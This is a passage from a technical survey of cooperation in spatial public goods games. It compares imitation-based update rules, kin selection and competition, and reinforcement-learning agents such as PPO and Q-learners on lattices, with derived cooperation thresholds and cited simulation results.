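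Two results for two-player games suggest that this isn't limited to square lattices or to starting with a single cooperator. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that birth-death updating gives the same condition as a freely mixing population on a broad class of graphs, including all those where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that on these equal-degree graphs weak selection never favours cooperation under birth-death updating, however many cooperators there are at the start and wherever they are placed, even if they start in a cluster.

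The death-birth threshold depends on the shape of the graph. Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions*, used pair approximation to derive a threshold of G²/(G + 2) for large random graphs in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. With groups of five, this is again 25/7, or 3.57. The threshold matches Wang and Szolnoki's formula for an infinite population with p(3) = 0, as expected, because such graphs have almost no triangles. Li and colleagues also found that, in the ordinary public goods game, cooperation has a better than 1/N chance of taking over exactly when it has a better chance than defection, so the "beneficial" and "favoured" conditions coincide in this case.

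The thresholds on the random graph and the lattice diverge as groups get larger. In groups of 25, the threshold is 23.1 on a random graph, close to the group size, but 16.0 on a square lattice, where neighbours are often neighbours of each other. On all the infinite lattices that Wang and Szolnoki examined, with between 3 and 24 neighbours per player, the death-birth threshold is between 64% and 71% of the group size. Structure therefore matters a good deal even under the death-birth rule, and the order of death and birth cannot fully explain the outcome.

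### Moving between the rules with inertia

Wang and Szolnoki also connected the two rules by varying how reluctant players are to change strategy. Their model uses imitation updating but first multiplies the chosen player's own fitness by e^τ, where τ measures inertia. At τ = 0, this is ordinary imitation updating. As τ becomes very negative, the weight on the player's own strategy approaches zero and the rule approaches death-birth updating.

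For any τ, the condition for cooperation is

π(0) > [2e^τ π(1) + k π(2)] / (k + 2e^τ).

Inertia thus sets how much weight the immediate neighbours get in the comparison and how much goes to players two steps away. With four neighbours and τ = 0, the immediate neighbours have a third of the weight. At τ = 2 they have 79%. On an infinite lattice the threshold becomes

r* = (50 + 25e^τ) / (14 + 5e^τ),

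which rises from 3.64 at τ = −2 to 3.95 at τ = 0, 4.61 at τ = 2 and 4.93 at τ = 4. It approaches 5, the birth-death value, as τ grows without limit. Only the threshold becomes the same, however. Players with extreme inertia almost never change strategy, while under birth-death updating somebody is replaced at every step.

Simulations agreed with these predictions. Wang and Szolnoki began with about half the players cooperating and checked whether the average share of cooperators ended above or below one half. They used two million runs for each setting on a lattice of 25 players, 10,000 runs with 400 players, and a single run with 10,000 players.

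Their explanation is that inertia slows the formation of clusters. In snapshots of the largest lattice after 100 rounds at r = 4, players with τ = −2 had sorted into large blocks. With τ = 4, the pattern was still close to random, so defectors had many cooperators to exploit.

The slow-clustering explanation fits poorly with another of their results. Under pairwise comparison, inertia also makes players slower to switch, yet the threshold in an infinite population is 5 at every value of τ. If slow clustering harmed cooperators, inertia should harm them there too. The derivation suggests a different cause. Once a player's own payoff helps it keep its place, a cooperator that raises a defecting neighbour's payoff makes that neighbour harder to displace as well as more likely to displace the cooperator. Under pairwise comparison, both effects exist even without inertia, so inertia can't add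 them.

### Helping relatives who are also rivals

Biologists studied the same problem before anyone studied games on graphs. When animals stay close to where they were born, their neighbours tend to be relatives, so an animal that helps its neighbours mostly helps its kin. But relatives also compete with each other for limited space. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that this competition can exactly cancel the benefit of helping kin.

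In the simplest version of Taylor's model, n asexual females breed on each patch. An altruist gives up c offspring and adds b offspring, which are shared equally among all n females on her patch, including herself. The mothers then die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability h or moves to a distant one, and the offspring on each patch then compete for its n breeding places. R is the average relatedness between a mother and a random offspring born on her patch.

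The altruist loses c offspring of her own and gains b offspring with average relatedness R. However, the patch has produced b − c extra offspring, and a fraction h of them stay and push out others. A fraction h of those pushed out were born on the same patch, and so are also related to her by R. The net effect is

−c + bR − h²(b − c)R.

Relatedness R depends on the fraction h of offspring that stay at home: R = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n]h²R. Substituting this into the net effect cancels h, and altruism spreads only if b/n > c, meaning that the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost.

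Suppose a patch has five females and 90% of offspring stay. Relatedness is then 0.57, and if competition did not matter, altruism would spread whenever b/c exceeded 1.76. Competition raises this threshold to 5. If all the offspring leave, relatedness falls to 0.2, but the threshold is still 5. In the notation of the public goods game, b/c is r and n is G, so Taylor's condition is r > G, the same as the birth-death threshold in a large population.

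In Taylor's analysis, altruism can still spread in such populations if offspring help one another just before they disperse, because the extra survivors then compete elsewhere. The threshold depends on when in the life cycle the help is given, and conditions are best for altruism just before individuals mix. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule, the condition for helping relatives, still works if one measures relatedness against the individuals with whom the altruist competes instead of against the whole population.

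Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, analysed helping on graphs with a fixed population size. Every additional offspring takes a place that somebody else would have had, so the effect of helping depends on who loses that place. Under birth-death updating, the recipient's offspring replace the recipient's immediate neighbours, who include the helper. Under death-birth updating, the loss falls on players two steps from the recipient, who are less closely related to the helper on average. Grafen and Archetti proved that when one individual is replaced at a time, losses one step away exactly cancel the advantage of living among relatives. If the losses fall further out, selection favours helping neighbours.

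In a population where everyone is replaced at once, as in Taylor's model, losses must spread more than two steps before selection favours helping neighbours. The distance at which the effects cancel therefore depends on how much generations overlap as well as on where the losses fall.

### Reproduction or survival

If the scale of competition is the real cause, one should be able to reverse the result without changing the order of birth and death. This is possible by letting payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares all four combinations for two-player games under weak selection:

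| Order of events | Payoffs affect who reproduces | Payoffs affect who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Death, then birth | Can favour cooperation | Never favours cooperation |
| Birth, then death | Never favours cooperation | Can favour cooperation |

The two combinations that can favour cooperation have the same threshold. In both, payoffs matter in the second step, when the choice is among the neighbours of the player already selected. Grafen and Archetti had already argued that the order of birth and death can't by itself be biologically significant, and the table supports their argument.

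Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli (2014), in *Social evolution in structured populations*, explain why it matters which step payoffs affect. Suppose players with higher payoffs are less likely to die, and neighbours compete to fill the place after each death. A player that survives denies its neighbours the chance to move in, so they bear the loss. If payoffs instead help players win places that are already empty, the losers are the other candidates, two steps away. Competition is narrower when payoffs affect the first step, even though that step selects from the whole population. In a large population, one player's better odds in that step barely change the odds of each distant player, but the place it gains or keeps comes at a neighbour's expense.

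Débarre and colleagues also allowed payoffs to act in both steps. In a large population where each player has k neighbours, their formula for the fixation probability implies that selection favours cooperation if

B₂ > k(C₁ + C₂),

where B₂ is the benefit acting in the second step, and C₁ and C₂ are the costs acting in each. Benefits in the first step drop out completely, but costs count in full wherever they fall. A cooperator that improves its neighbours' survival under death-birth updating gets no credit for it, while one that improves their reproduction does.

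### Mixing the rules

Few real populations alternate strictly between one death and one birth, and neither has to come first. Zukewich and colleagues therefore studied a rule that uses death-birth updating with probability q at each step and birth-death updating otherwise. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restates their result that, in the two-player game with benefit b and cost c, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k/q.

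With four neighbours, the b/c required for cooperation rises from 4 under pure death-birth updating to 8 when half the steps are death-birth and 40 when one in ten is. Cooperation is impossible at every ratio only under pure birth-death updating (q = 0). Zukewich and colleagues conclude that this is a special case at a critical point, where kin selection and kin competition exactly balance, and that results obtained under it may not hold if the model changes slightly.

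The two rules differ less in the public goods game, because a contributor always gets something back. Combining the two lattice conditions in the same proportions gives a threshold of 25/(5 + 2q) for groups of five in an infinite population, where q is the fraction of death-birth steps. The threshold is 4.17 for an even mixture and 4.81 when one step in ten is death-birth. A little death-birth updating therefore breaks the exact balance, as Zukewich and colleagues say, but lowers the threshold only slightly. Ordinary imitation updating has the same threshold as a mixture with two death-birth steps for every birth-death step.

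It is less clear how far this carries over to irregular graphs. Brewster and colleagues extended the mixed rule to arbitrary graphs, but only for strategies with fixed fitness, not for games in which payoffs depend on the neighbours.

### Competing with one's own partners

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, removed space to isolate the effect of playing against a rival. Each player in their freely mixing population has k partners, and two rivals then compare payoffs. In one version all partners are random, while in the other the two rivals are always partners of each other, as neighbours on a lattice usually are.

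In the snowdrift game, this small change lowers cooperation considerably. With b = 2 and c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from two thirds to four ninths when each player's rival is one of its four partners. If shovelling takes enough effort, cooperators die out, although some would always survive without the change.

This result changes how to interpret Hauert and Doebeli's finding that lattices often reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. They compared the lattice with a population in which players did not compete with their partners. When Hauert and Miękisz compared it with a population in which players did compete with their partners, the lattice always increased cooperation. By this account, clustering helps cooperators in the snowdrift game too, but they are harmed by having to help the players who may replace them.

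Hauert and Miękisz conclude that cooperators do better the less their partners and competitors overlap. This explains why death-birth updating favours cooperators more than birth-death updating does, but in a public goods game partners and competitors always overlap to some extent. Two players competing for an empty place share at least the group centred on it, and on the square lattice diagonal rivals share as many groups as immediate neighbours do. Death-birth updating still lowers the threshold from 5 to 3.57, because a cooperator's neighbours remain more cooperative than its rivals' neighbours.

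### Why strong selection gives a different answer

Pairwise comparison compares immediate neighbours, though it has no separate death and birth steps. Under weak selection, the probability of copying depends linearly on the difference between the two payoffs, and the condition for cooperation is again π(0) > π(1). Wang and Szolnoki therefore obtain the same threshold as for birth-death updating, (N − 1)G/(N − G), which is 5 for groups of five in an infinite population. In the strong-selection simulations with the same rule, however, cooperators survived from about r = 3.74.

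The two thresholds measure different things. Under weak selection, payoffs begin to favour cooperators at 5, which lies between the 3.74 at which some cooperators persist and the 5.49 they need to take over completely.

Differences in the patterns that form on the lattice probably matter too. Under weak selection, players copy each other almost at random, which creates clusters with ragged edges. Defectors earn more than the cooperators they meet, on average across the lattice, until r passes 5. That average includes both straight edges, where cooperators earn more even at much lower r, and lone defectors, who earn more than the cooperators around them.

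Strong selection changes how often each of these situations occurs. Isolated cooperators soon disappear, leaving the rest in compact groups with more favourable edges. A lone defector spreads quickly, but it then has defectors for neighbours and loses much of its payoff. Weak selection can't reshape the population in this way, because random copying keeps breaking up any pattern that payoff differences create.

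If this is right, more noise in the Fermi rule should bring the two results together. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) varied the noise K on a lattice of 10,000 players in groups of five. At low noise, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a range of r. Near K = 10 this range vanished, and the whole population ended up with one strategy or the other. The switch between the two was abrupt, like the one at r = 5 in a freely mixing population.

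The claim that structure doesn't help cooperators under pairwise comparison therefore applies only to weak selection. On the same graph and with the same update rule, cooperators can survive well inside the dilemma range if payoffs matter more. Selection strength can also reverse the effect of changing the rule. Wang and Szolnoki found that inertia always hinders cooperation under weak selection in their imitation model, but they cite earlier work under strong selection in which a suitable amount of inertia promoted it.

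The result also depends on all positions in the graph being alike. On Wang and Su's two large stars with linked hubs, weak selection under pairwise comparison favours cooperation once r exceeds 2.67, even though a leaf does not profit from its own contribution until r reaches about 4.

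## The case that structure does not help agents that follow their own reward

An agent that learns from its own reward responds only to how much it gains or loses by contributing. In the public goods game, that amount is the same whatever its neighbours do, so being in a cluster of cooperators raises the agent's reward but gives it no reason to contribute.

### The gradient of an agent's own payoff

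This follows from the payoff function alone. Suppose agent i contributes to each of its pools with probability p_i, and each contribution costs 1. In a group of G members, its expected payoff is

(r/G) × (p_i + the sum of the other members' probabilities) − p_i.

The gradient is the rate at which this payoff changes as p_i rises. The other members' probabilities don't depend on p_i, so they drop out and leave r/G − 1. On a graph where everyone has the same number of neighbours, each agent belongs to G groups, and the gradient of its total income is

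G × (r/G − 1) = r − G.

On the square lattice at r = 4, the gradient is −1, so an agent gains 1 by defecting whether its neighbors cooperate or defect. An agent deep inside a cluster of cooperators earns 15 over its five games if it contributes and 16 if it doesn't. An agent deep among defectors earns −1 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't.

For the policy-gradient agent described earlier, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), the average adjustment to θ after each round is

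η (r − G) p(1 − p).

The neighbours' choices make the agent's reward fluctuate, which adds noise to the adjustments but doesn't push them in either direction. If r = 4, the step size η is 0.1 and the agent starts at p = 0.5, the first adjustment lowers θ by 0.025 on average, which takes p to 0.494. On the average path, p reaches 0.25 after about 49 adjustments, 0.1 after 133 and 0.01 after about 1,080. The fall slows because an agent that rarely contributes gets little evidence about what contributing earns.

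At r = 6, the same agent's p rises towards 1 at the same speed, and at r = 5 its rewards don't push p in either direction. The agent's threshold is therefore r = 5, the group size, wherever it is on the lattice and whatever its neighbours do.

The argument assumes that an agent's choice in one round doesn't affect what others do in later rounds. This assumption may not hold for agents that can see and react to their neighbours.

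### Agents in groups of different sizes

On an irregular graph, an agent may belong to groups of several sizes. If it belongs to m groups with sizes G₁, G₂, …, G_m, the same algebra gives a gradient of

r × (1/G₁ + 1/G₂ + … + 1/G_m) − m.

This is positive when r exceeds the harmonic mean of the agent's group sizes, which is m divided by the sum in brackets. The threshold is the same whether the agent adds up its payoffs or averages them.

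| Agent | Groups it belongs to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent on the square lattice | five groups of 5 | 5 |
| Leaf of a star with nine leaves | one group of 2, one of 10 | 3.33 |
| Hub of the same star | nine groups of 2, one of 10 | 2.17 |
| Any agent on a complete graph of ten | ten groups of 10 | 10 |

Small groups count most in the harmonic mean because an agent gets back a larger share of its contribution from them. The hub of the star has the lowest threshold because nine of its ten groups have only two members. On a complete graph of N agents, everyone belongs to N groups of size N, so the threshold is N.

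At r = 3, the hub gains 3.8 by contributing to its ten pools, while a leaf loses 0.2 by contributing to its two. So the hub learns to contribute and the leaves learn not to. Each leaf then earns 1.8, although it would earn 4 if everyone contributed.

Own-reward learners sometimes need a lower r than copiers. On this star, even the leaves start contributing below the copying thresholds, which are 4 for death-birth updating and 4.6 for pairwise comparison. On the two joined stars with payoffs added up, copiers can need a lower r than own-reward learners, because death-birth updating favours cooperation from r = 1.54, which is too low for any agent to profit from contributing.

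The graph therefore affects agents that learn from their own reward only through the sizes of their groups. Smaller groups lower the value of r at which the dilemma ends and contributing becomes worthwhile for an agent. Below that value, no arrangement of neighbours makes contributing worthwhile.

Even the effect of group size depends on r staying fixed, because a larger group then splits the same return into smaller shares. In a cache of checked results, each entry may instead be worth b to every agent that can read it, however many there are. Then r equals bG, and an agent's own return from adding an entry is always b. On every graph, the agent learns to contribute when b exceeds its contribution of 1.

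### Policy-gradient agents on a lattice

In *PPO-ACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the lattice game with groups of five, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. The lattice was 200 by 200, with 40,000 agents, and each agent's reward was its total payoff from its five games.

All the agents used the same neural network, which took an agent's own last choice and its neighbours' choices as inputs. Training credited each action only with the payoff of the agent that took it, so the agents did not learn to maximise their joint payoff even though they shared a network. The network follows an average of the individual gradients, and the predicted threshold is still 5.

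The results match this prediction. Plain PPO ended in defection at every r below 5, gave mixed results at 5 and reached full cooperation above 5. When agents on the same lattice instead copied others by the Fermi rule, some cooperators survived from r = 3.7 upward. In runs at r = 4 that started with cooperators on one half of the lattice and defectors on the other, all the PPO agents were defecting within ten iterations, while about 57% of the copiers were still cooperating at the end.

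*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, again with 50 runs at each value of r. It adds a version called MAPPO, in which a second network takes the whole lattice as input during training and estimates future reward. This made the results steadier but left the threshold at r = 5. At that value, where contributing neither raises nor lowers an agent's own payoff, an average of 42.5% of MAPPO agents cooperated.

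Yang and colleagues also tested an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping one's choices unpredictable, and found that a larger bonus produced some cooperation below r = 5. They suggest that random contributions help the agents escape from defection, but the gradient offers a simpler explanation. In the one-parameter policy above, a bonus of weight ρ makes θ settle at (r − 5)/ρ instead of falling without limit. With ρ = 0.05 and r = 4.9, the agent keeps contributing about 12% of the time, purely because the bonus rewards unpredictability. The same bonus keeps contributions below 100% when r is above 5, and Yang and colleagues did find that a large bonus slowed the approach to full cooperation there.

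The same study ran a sharper test by changing the rewards. Each agent received a bonus of 0.75 points for every cooperator in the group it hosted, including itself. Contributing therefore earned an agent an extra 0.75, which made the gradient r − 4.25. The switch from full defection to full cooperation came between r = 4.3 and r = 4.4, close to the predicted 4.25. The snapshots showed no lasting clusters of cooperators, even in runs where cooperation took over the whole lattice.

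### Cooperation after training at a higher r

The main result of the first PPO study is harder to reconcile with the gradient. Its method, PPO-ACT, first trains the network for 1,000 iterations at r = 5. It then resets the agents' choices, lowers r and trains the same network for another 9,000 iterations. Agents trained this way often cooperate at values of r where agents trained with plain PPO always defect.

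Nearly every run ended with everyone cooperating or nobody cooperating. The reported 95% confidence intervals for the average share of cooperators therefore imply how many of the 50 runs ended in cooperation:

| r in the second phase | 95% interval | Implied number of cooperative runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.48–0.76 | 31 |
| 3.2 | 0.26–0.54 | 20 |
| 4.0 | 0.66–0.90 | 39 |
| 4.7 | 0.84–1.00 | 46 |

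At r = 4.9 and above, every run ended in cooperation. Below that, cooperative runs generally became more common as r rose, but there were more at r = 3.0 than at 3.2. One would not expect this pattern if cooperation depended on r passing some critical value.

Yang and colleagues describe two runs that started with the lattice divided into halves. At r = 4, 96.3% of agents cooperated in the first iteration of the second phase, and all cooperated from the second iteration onwards. At r = 3, cooperation also began at 96.3% and was 100% from the second to the fifth iteration. It then fell in a series of swings, and by iteration 27 everyone was defecting.

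In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues attribute cooperation to tight clusters of cooperators with defectors around the edges. That can't explain why cooperation lasted in the run at r = 4, because after the first iteration there were no defectors for a cluster to keep out. The shared network better explains the all-or-nothing results, since any change in the policy changes all 40,000 agents at once.

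Cooperation might last because pre-training leaves the policy saturated, with agents so likely to contribute that they almost never try defecting. This is a hypothesis, not a finding of the study. A policy-gradient agent learns that defecting earns more reward only if it sometimes defects. In the one-parameter example at r = 4, p takes about 1,080 adjustments to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, but about 100,000 to fall from 0.9999 to 0.5.

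Slow learning alone may not be enough, because Yang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that enlarges small gradients. The policy would have to be so extreme that agents hardly ever defected. If each agent defected with a probability of one in a million, the 40,000 agents would still defect about 360 times over the second phase. At one in a billion, they would probably never defect.

The effects of the entropy bonus fit this hypothesis. In MAPPO agents without pre-training, a larger bonus produced more cooperation below r = 5. In the pre-trained agents, a larger bonus during the second phase made full cooperation harder to reach. Both results make sense if the rewards favour defection and the bonus pulls policies away from both full defection and full cooperation.

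The collapse at r = 3 shows that at least one pre-trained policy could still change. That policy may have been less saturated, or the fall in payoffs may have started the change. When everyone cooperates, each agent earns 20 at r = 5 but only 10 at r = 3, so a network that still predicts the old payoffs will at first score contributing as worse than predicted.

Alternatively, the agents may have learned to contribute only while their neighbours did, which could reduce a defector's payoff in later rounds. One could test between these explanations by forcing one choice in every thousand to be a defection during the second phase, which would give the network about 40 examples of defection in each iteration. If cooperation below r = 5 then disappeared, saturation would be the likely explanation for the original result. If it survived, the agents' reactions to one another would be the better explanation.

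### Other rules that do not copy

Game theorists studied players that ignore their neighbours' incomes long before researchers trained PPO agents on lattices. Under **myopic best response**, a player switches to the move that would have earned it the most against its neighbours' last moves. In the public goods game, such a player contributes when r exceeds the harmonic mean of its group sizes and defects when r is below it. The policy-gradient agent ends up making the same choice, but the best-response player does so in one step.

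Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best responders playing two-player games on lattices, random networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks. When half the players cooperated at the start, the type of network had practically no effect on the outcome. They had expected this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the best reply, but were more surprised to find it in the snowdrift game, where the best reply depends on what the neighbours do. They doubt that results from models of imitation apply to people's economic decisions, because people making such decisions probably reason more like best responders than like imitators.

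**Introspection dynamics** is a probabilistic version of best response. A randomly chosen player compares its current payoff with what the other action would have earned it, and the more it would gain by switching, the more likely it is to switch. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) extends earlier work by Couto and Pal on games, such as the public goods game, in which the gain from switching doesn't depend on the other players. In the long run, each player in these games takes each action with a fixed probability, independently of what the others do.

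Their result concerns a single group, but the same property holds for the sum of a player's five games on a lattice. If β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice, a lattice player contributes with probability

1/(1 + exp(β(G − r))).

With β = 1 and groups of five, players cooperate 27% of the time at r = 4 and 73% of the time at r = 6. Because they choose independently of one another, cooperators cluster only by chance.

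Under **aspiration dynamics**, a player compares its payoff with a target and is more likely to switch actions if it has fallen short. It doesn't need to know what the other action would have earned. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, proved that under weak selection, where payoffs barely affect switching, the network has no effect on which of two strategies is more common in a two-player game. Players switch almost independently, so each one meets both strategies equally often on average. The strategy that earns more against this even mixture becomes more common.

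In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that strategy is always defection. The proof holds for every network, including those where some links matter more than others, and for players with different targets. Simulations with 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks gave the same result. The result changes if players set a higher target when they defect than when they cooperate. Defectors are then dissatisfied more often, and cooperation can become more common than defection.

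The proof concerns two-player games, but its reasoning also applies to the public goods game. Against an even mixture, an agent earns more on average by contributing when r exceeds the harmonic mean of its group sizes. Under weak selection, an aspiration learner therefore has the same threshold as a policy-gradient agent.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compared copying with introspection and aspiration dynamics in a game where all N players form one group. It calculated the long-run share of cooperators for tens of thousands of combinations of settings, with two to eight players who contributed different amounts. Under both introspection and aspiration dynamics, cooperators never held a majority when r was below N, but they held one in 90% of the combinations with r above N. In the other 10%, payoffs probably had no influence on choices, which leaves the share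 at exactly one half.

Under the two copying rules, cooperators were never in the majority, even when the multiplication factor was above N and every player would gain by contributing. Foster and colleagues proved that this must happen under a broad class of copying rules whenever every defector earns more than every cooperator. Simulations with 100 players showed the same pattern, although the share of cooperators among aspiration learners only just passed one half.

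### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

The gradient is independent of the neighbours' choices only because each contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Suppose instead that a pool pays B to each of its five members if at least three contribute, and nothing otherwise. Contributing still costs 1.

An agent's contribution now makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four contribute. If each of them contributes with probability p, the chance of that is 6p²(1 − p)², so the gradient is

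6B p²(1 − p)² − 1.

Let B = 4. When neighbours contribute half the time (p = 0.5), the agent's contribution is decisive 37.5% of the time and the gradient is +0.5, so the agent learns to contribute. When they rarely contribute (p = 0.1), its contribution is decisive only 4.9% of the time and the gradient is −0.81, so it learns to defect. At p = 0.9 the gradient is also −0.81, because the others will almost certainly reach three contributions without it.

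The gradient is positive when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. An agent's position on the graph now matters, because its neighbours' behaviour affects whether it learns to contribute more or less. A group of agents who contribute about half the time could keep supplying the good while agents elsewhere on the graph stop contributing.

The learning rule also affects when cooperation is favoured. In *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2014) derived the conditions for freely mixing populations under weak selection. For each possible number k of cooperators among the other members of a group, they subtract a defector's payoff from a cooperator's. Under aspiration dynamics, they weight each difference by the number of ways to choose those k cooperators, and cooperation is favoured if the total is positive. When agents instead copy others by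 pairwise comparison, every difference gets the same weight.

In the ordinary public goods game, the difference is r/G − 1 for every k, so the weights don't matter and both conditions reduce to r > G. For the good that needs three contributors out of five, the difference is B − 1 when k = 2 and −1 otherwise. The weights for k = 0 to 4 are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so aspiration dynamics favours contributing when 6B > 16, or B > 2.67. Copying favours it only when B > 5. At B = 4, the two rules therefore lead to opposite results even without a graph.

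Roca and colleagues found a similar exception in the stag hunt, a two-player game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the best reply to a defector. When only a third of the players cooperated at the start, best responders on a lattice reached full cooperation over roughly twice as wide a range of payoffs as in a freely mixing population. Isolated cooperators soon switched to defecting, but some clusters survived and grew. When two thirds cooperated at the start, the lattice had the opposite effect and helped clusters of defectors.

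A graph can also help players who choose their best replies in a game where it harms players who copy one another. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) studied a game with a third strategy halfway between cooperating and defecting. For some payoffs, this strategy and defection form a snowdrift game. When players copied one another, defectors did better on a lattice than in a mixed population. When players chose their best replies, both cooperative strategies survived on the lattice, because a player could take up a strategy that none of its neighbours was using.

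In a related game, having fewer neighbours both helps and hinders cooperation among best responders. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) lets snowdrift players solve the problem for themselves alone. A cooperator's share of the work costs 1 if its partner also cooperates and 2 if it doesn't. With four neighbours, cooperation persisted roughly when solving the problem alone cost more than 1.75 and the benefit of solving it was above 2.33. With eight neighbours, those thresholds were 1.88 and 2.14. Cooperation among players with fewer neighbours could therefore survive when solving the problem alone cost less, but it needed a larger benefit.

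## The case that learning agents can cooperate on a lattice without copying

The gradient r − G covers only one round, but agents that observe each other can react to past choices. If neighbours are more likely to contribute after seeing a contribution, contributing lowers an agent's payoff now but raises it later. An agent that gives enough weight to later rewards could learn to contribute at values of r well below the group size, without copying anyone.

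### How a contribution can pay off later

Players who meet repeatedly can base their choices on earlier rounds. Under tit-for-tat, the best-known such strategy, a player cooperates first and then repeats whatever its partner did last. Game theorists call cooperation sustained this way direct reciprocity.

On the square lattice, an agent has four neighbours to influence. Suppose its reward comes only from the group it hosts, and each contribution costs 1. Contributing then loses it 1 − r/5 in the current round. Suppose also that seeing the contribution raises each neighbour's chance of contributing in the next round by d. The agent can expect 4d extra contributions, each worth r/5 to it. With a discount factor of γ, contributing pays if

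4dγr/5 > 1 − r/5, or r > 5/(1 + 4dγ).

If the neighbours don't respond (d = 0) or the agent ignores the future (γ = 0), the threshold is 5, as before. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.2, it falls to 2.9.

Harsher reactions can lower the threshold for r much further. Suppose every agent contributes until it sees a neighbour defect, and then never contributes again. An agent that keeps contributing earns r − 1 every round, for a discounted total of 10(r − 1) when γ = 0.9. If it defects, it earns 4r/5 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is better whenever r exceeds about 1.09.

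However, if an agent's neighbours defect regardless of what it does, defecting is its best policy at every r below 5. Full defection therefore remains a stable outcome, so we can't tell from the payoffs alone which outcome learning agents will reach.

### What two learners settle on

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent remembered what both had done in the last round and learned with an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. In one version of the game, each agent received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1.5 and the cooperator got −0.2.

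Only three pairs of strategies were stable, and tit-for-tat was not among them. In the first, both agents always defected. In the second, they cooperated only if both had cooperated in the last round, so a single mistake usually ended cooperation. The third was win-stay, lose-shift, under which an agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner gains 0.5, then loses 1 in the next round, when both defect, before cooperation resumes. If exploration is rare, the loss outweighs the gain when γ is above 0.5. The strategy of always defecting is stable at any γ.

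Barfuss and Meylahn also calculated where the agents would end up if every update used exact averages instead of single noisy experiences. At most 40–50% of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When they restored the noise, the share rose above 80%, apparently because chance fluctuations dislodged agents from the other two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. Agents that explored or overwrote old experience too quickly mostly ended up defecting. Reaching high cooperation took about a million rounds, or about 100,000 if the agents updated in large batches.

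The chance of meeting again also affects cooperation on networks. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini had agents on a regular network learn to play a Prisoner's Dilemma that was only sometimes repeated. Cooperation emerged only when the probability of repetition passed a threshold.

### Q-learners in the public goods game

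Most studies have found that Q-learning doesn't produce cooperation on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, according to Fan, Song and colleagues in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*. In many such models, agents know only their own last action, so they can't respond to their neighbours.

In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 lattice. Each agent had its own Q-table covering three situations: more neighbours cooperating than defecting, equal numbers of each, or fewer cooperating. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01.

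Cooperation appeared among the Q-learners above r = 3.29. When players on the same lattice copied each other by the Fermi rule, it appeared only above 4.59, or 4.80 if they all updated at once, as the Q-learners did. The Q-learners' share of cooperators began near one half, fell and levelled off, leaving cooperators scattered evenly across the lattice with no visible clusters. Cooperators among the copiers formed clusters that kept changing shape. At r = 4.60, about 13% of the copiers cooperated.

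Zheng and colleagues trace the Q-learners' cooperation to situations in which most neighbours defect, meaning that at most one cooperates. The table gives an agent's payoffs at r = 3.32 with zero, one and two cooperating neighbours.

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

Defecting always earns 0.34 more in the current round. But if an agent with one cooperating neighbour defects, that neighbour may stop contributing, which leaves the agent with nothing. If the agent contributes instead, it may gain a second cooperating neighbour, and either action would then earn more. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives these later payoffs a lot of weight. In a typical agent, the values of contributing and defecting stayed close. Defecting usually had the higher value, but contributing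 sometimes did, more often at r = 3.4.

After an initial period, cooperators also earned more on average than defectors. With the same neighbours, a cooperator earns 0.34 less than a defector, and each cooperating neighbour adds 0.66 to a player's payoff, so on average cooperators must have had at least half a cooperating neighbour more than defectors. Neighbours' choices were therefore correlated even though the snapshots showed no clusters, perhaps because contributions came in small, short bursts.

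At r = 3.32, cooperation emerged only if agents forgot slowly (a low learning rate) and gave future rewards a lot of weight (a high discount factor), as one would expect from the repeated-game argument.

In another version, agents could opt out of the game for a fixed income of 1. This lowered the threshold to 2.02, because opting out kept defectors from spreading. But between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, raising r reduced cooperation. Zheng and colleagues explain that agents in this range wavered between opting out and defecting, which made the future harder to predict and planning for it less useful.

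#### One group or five

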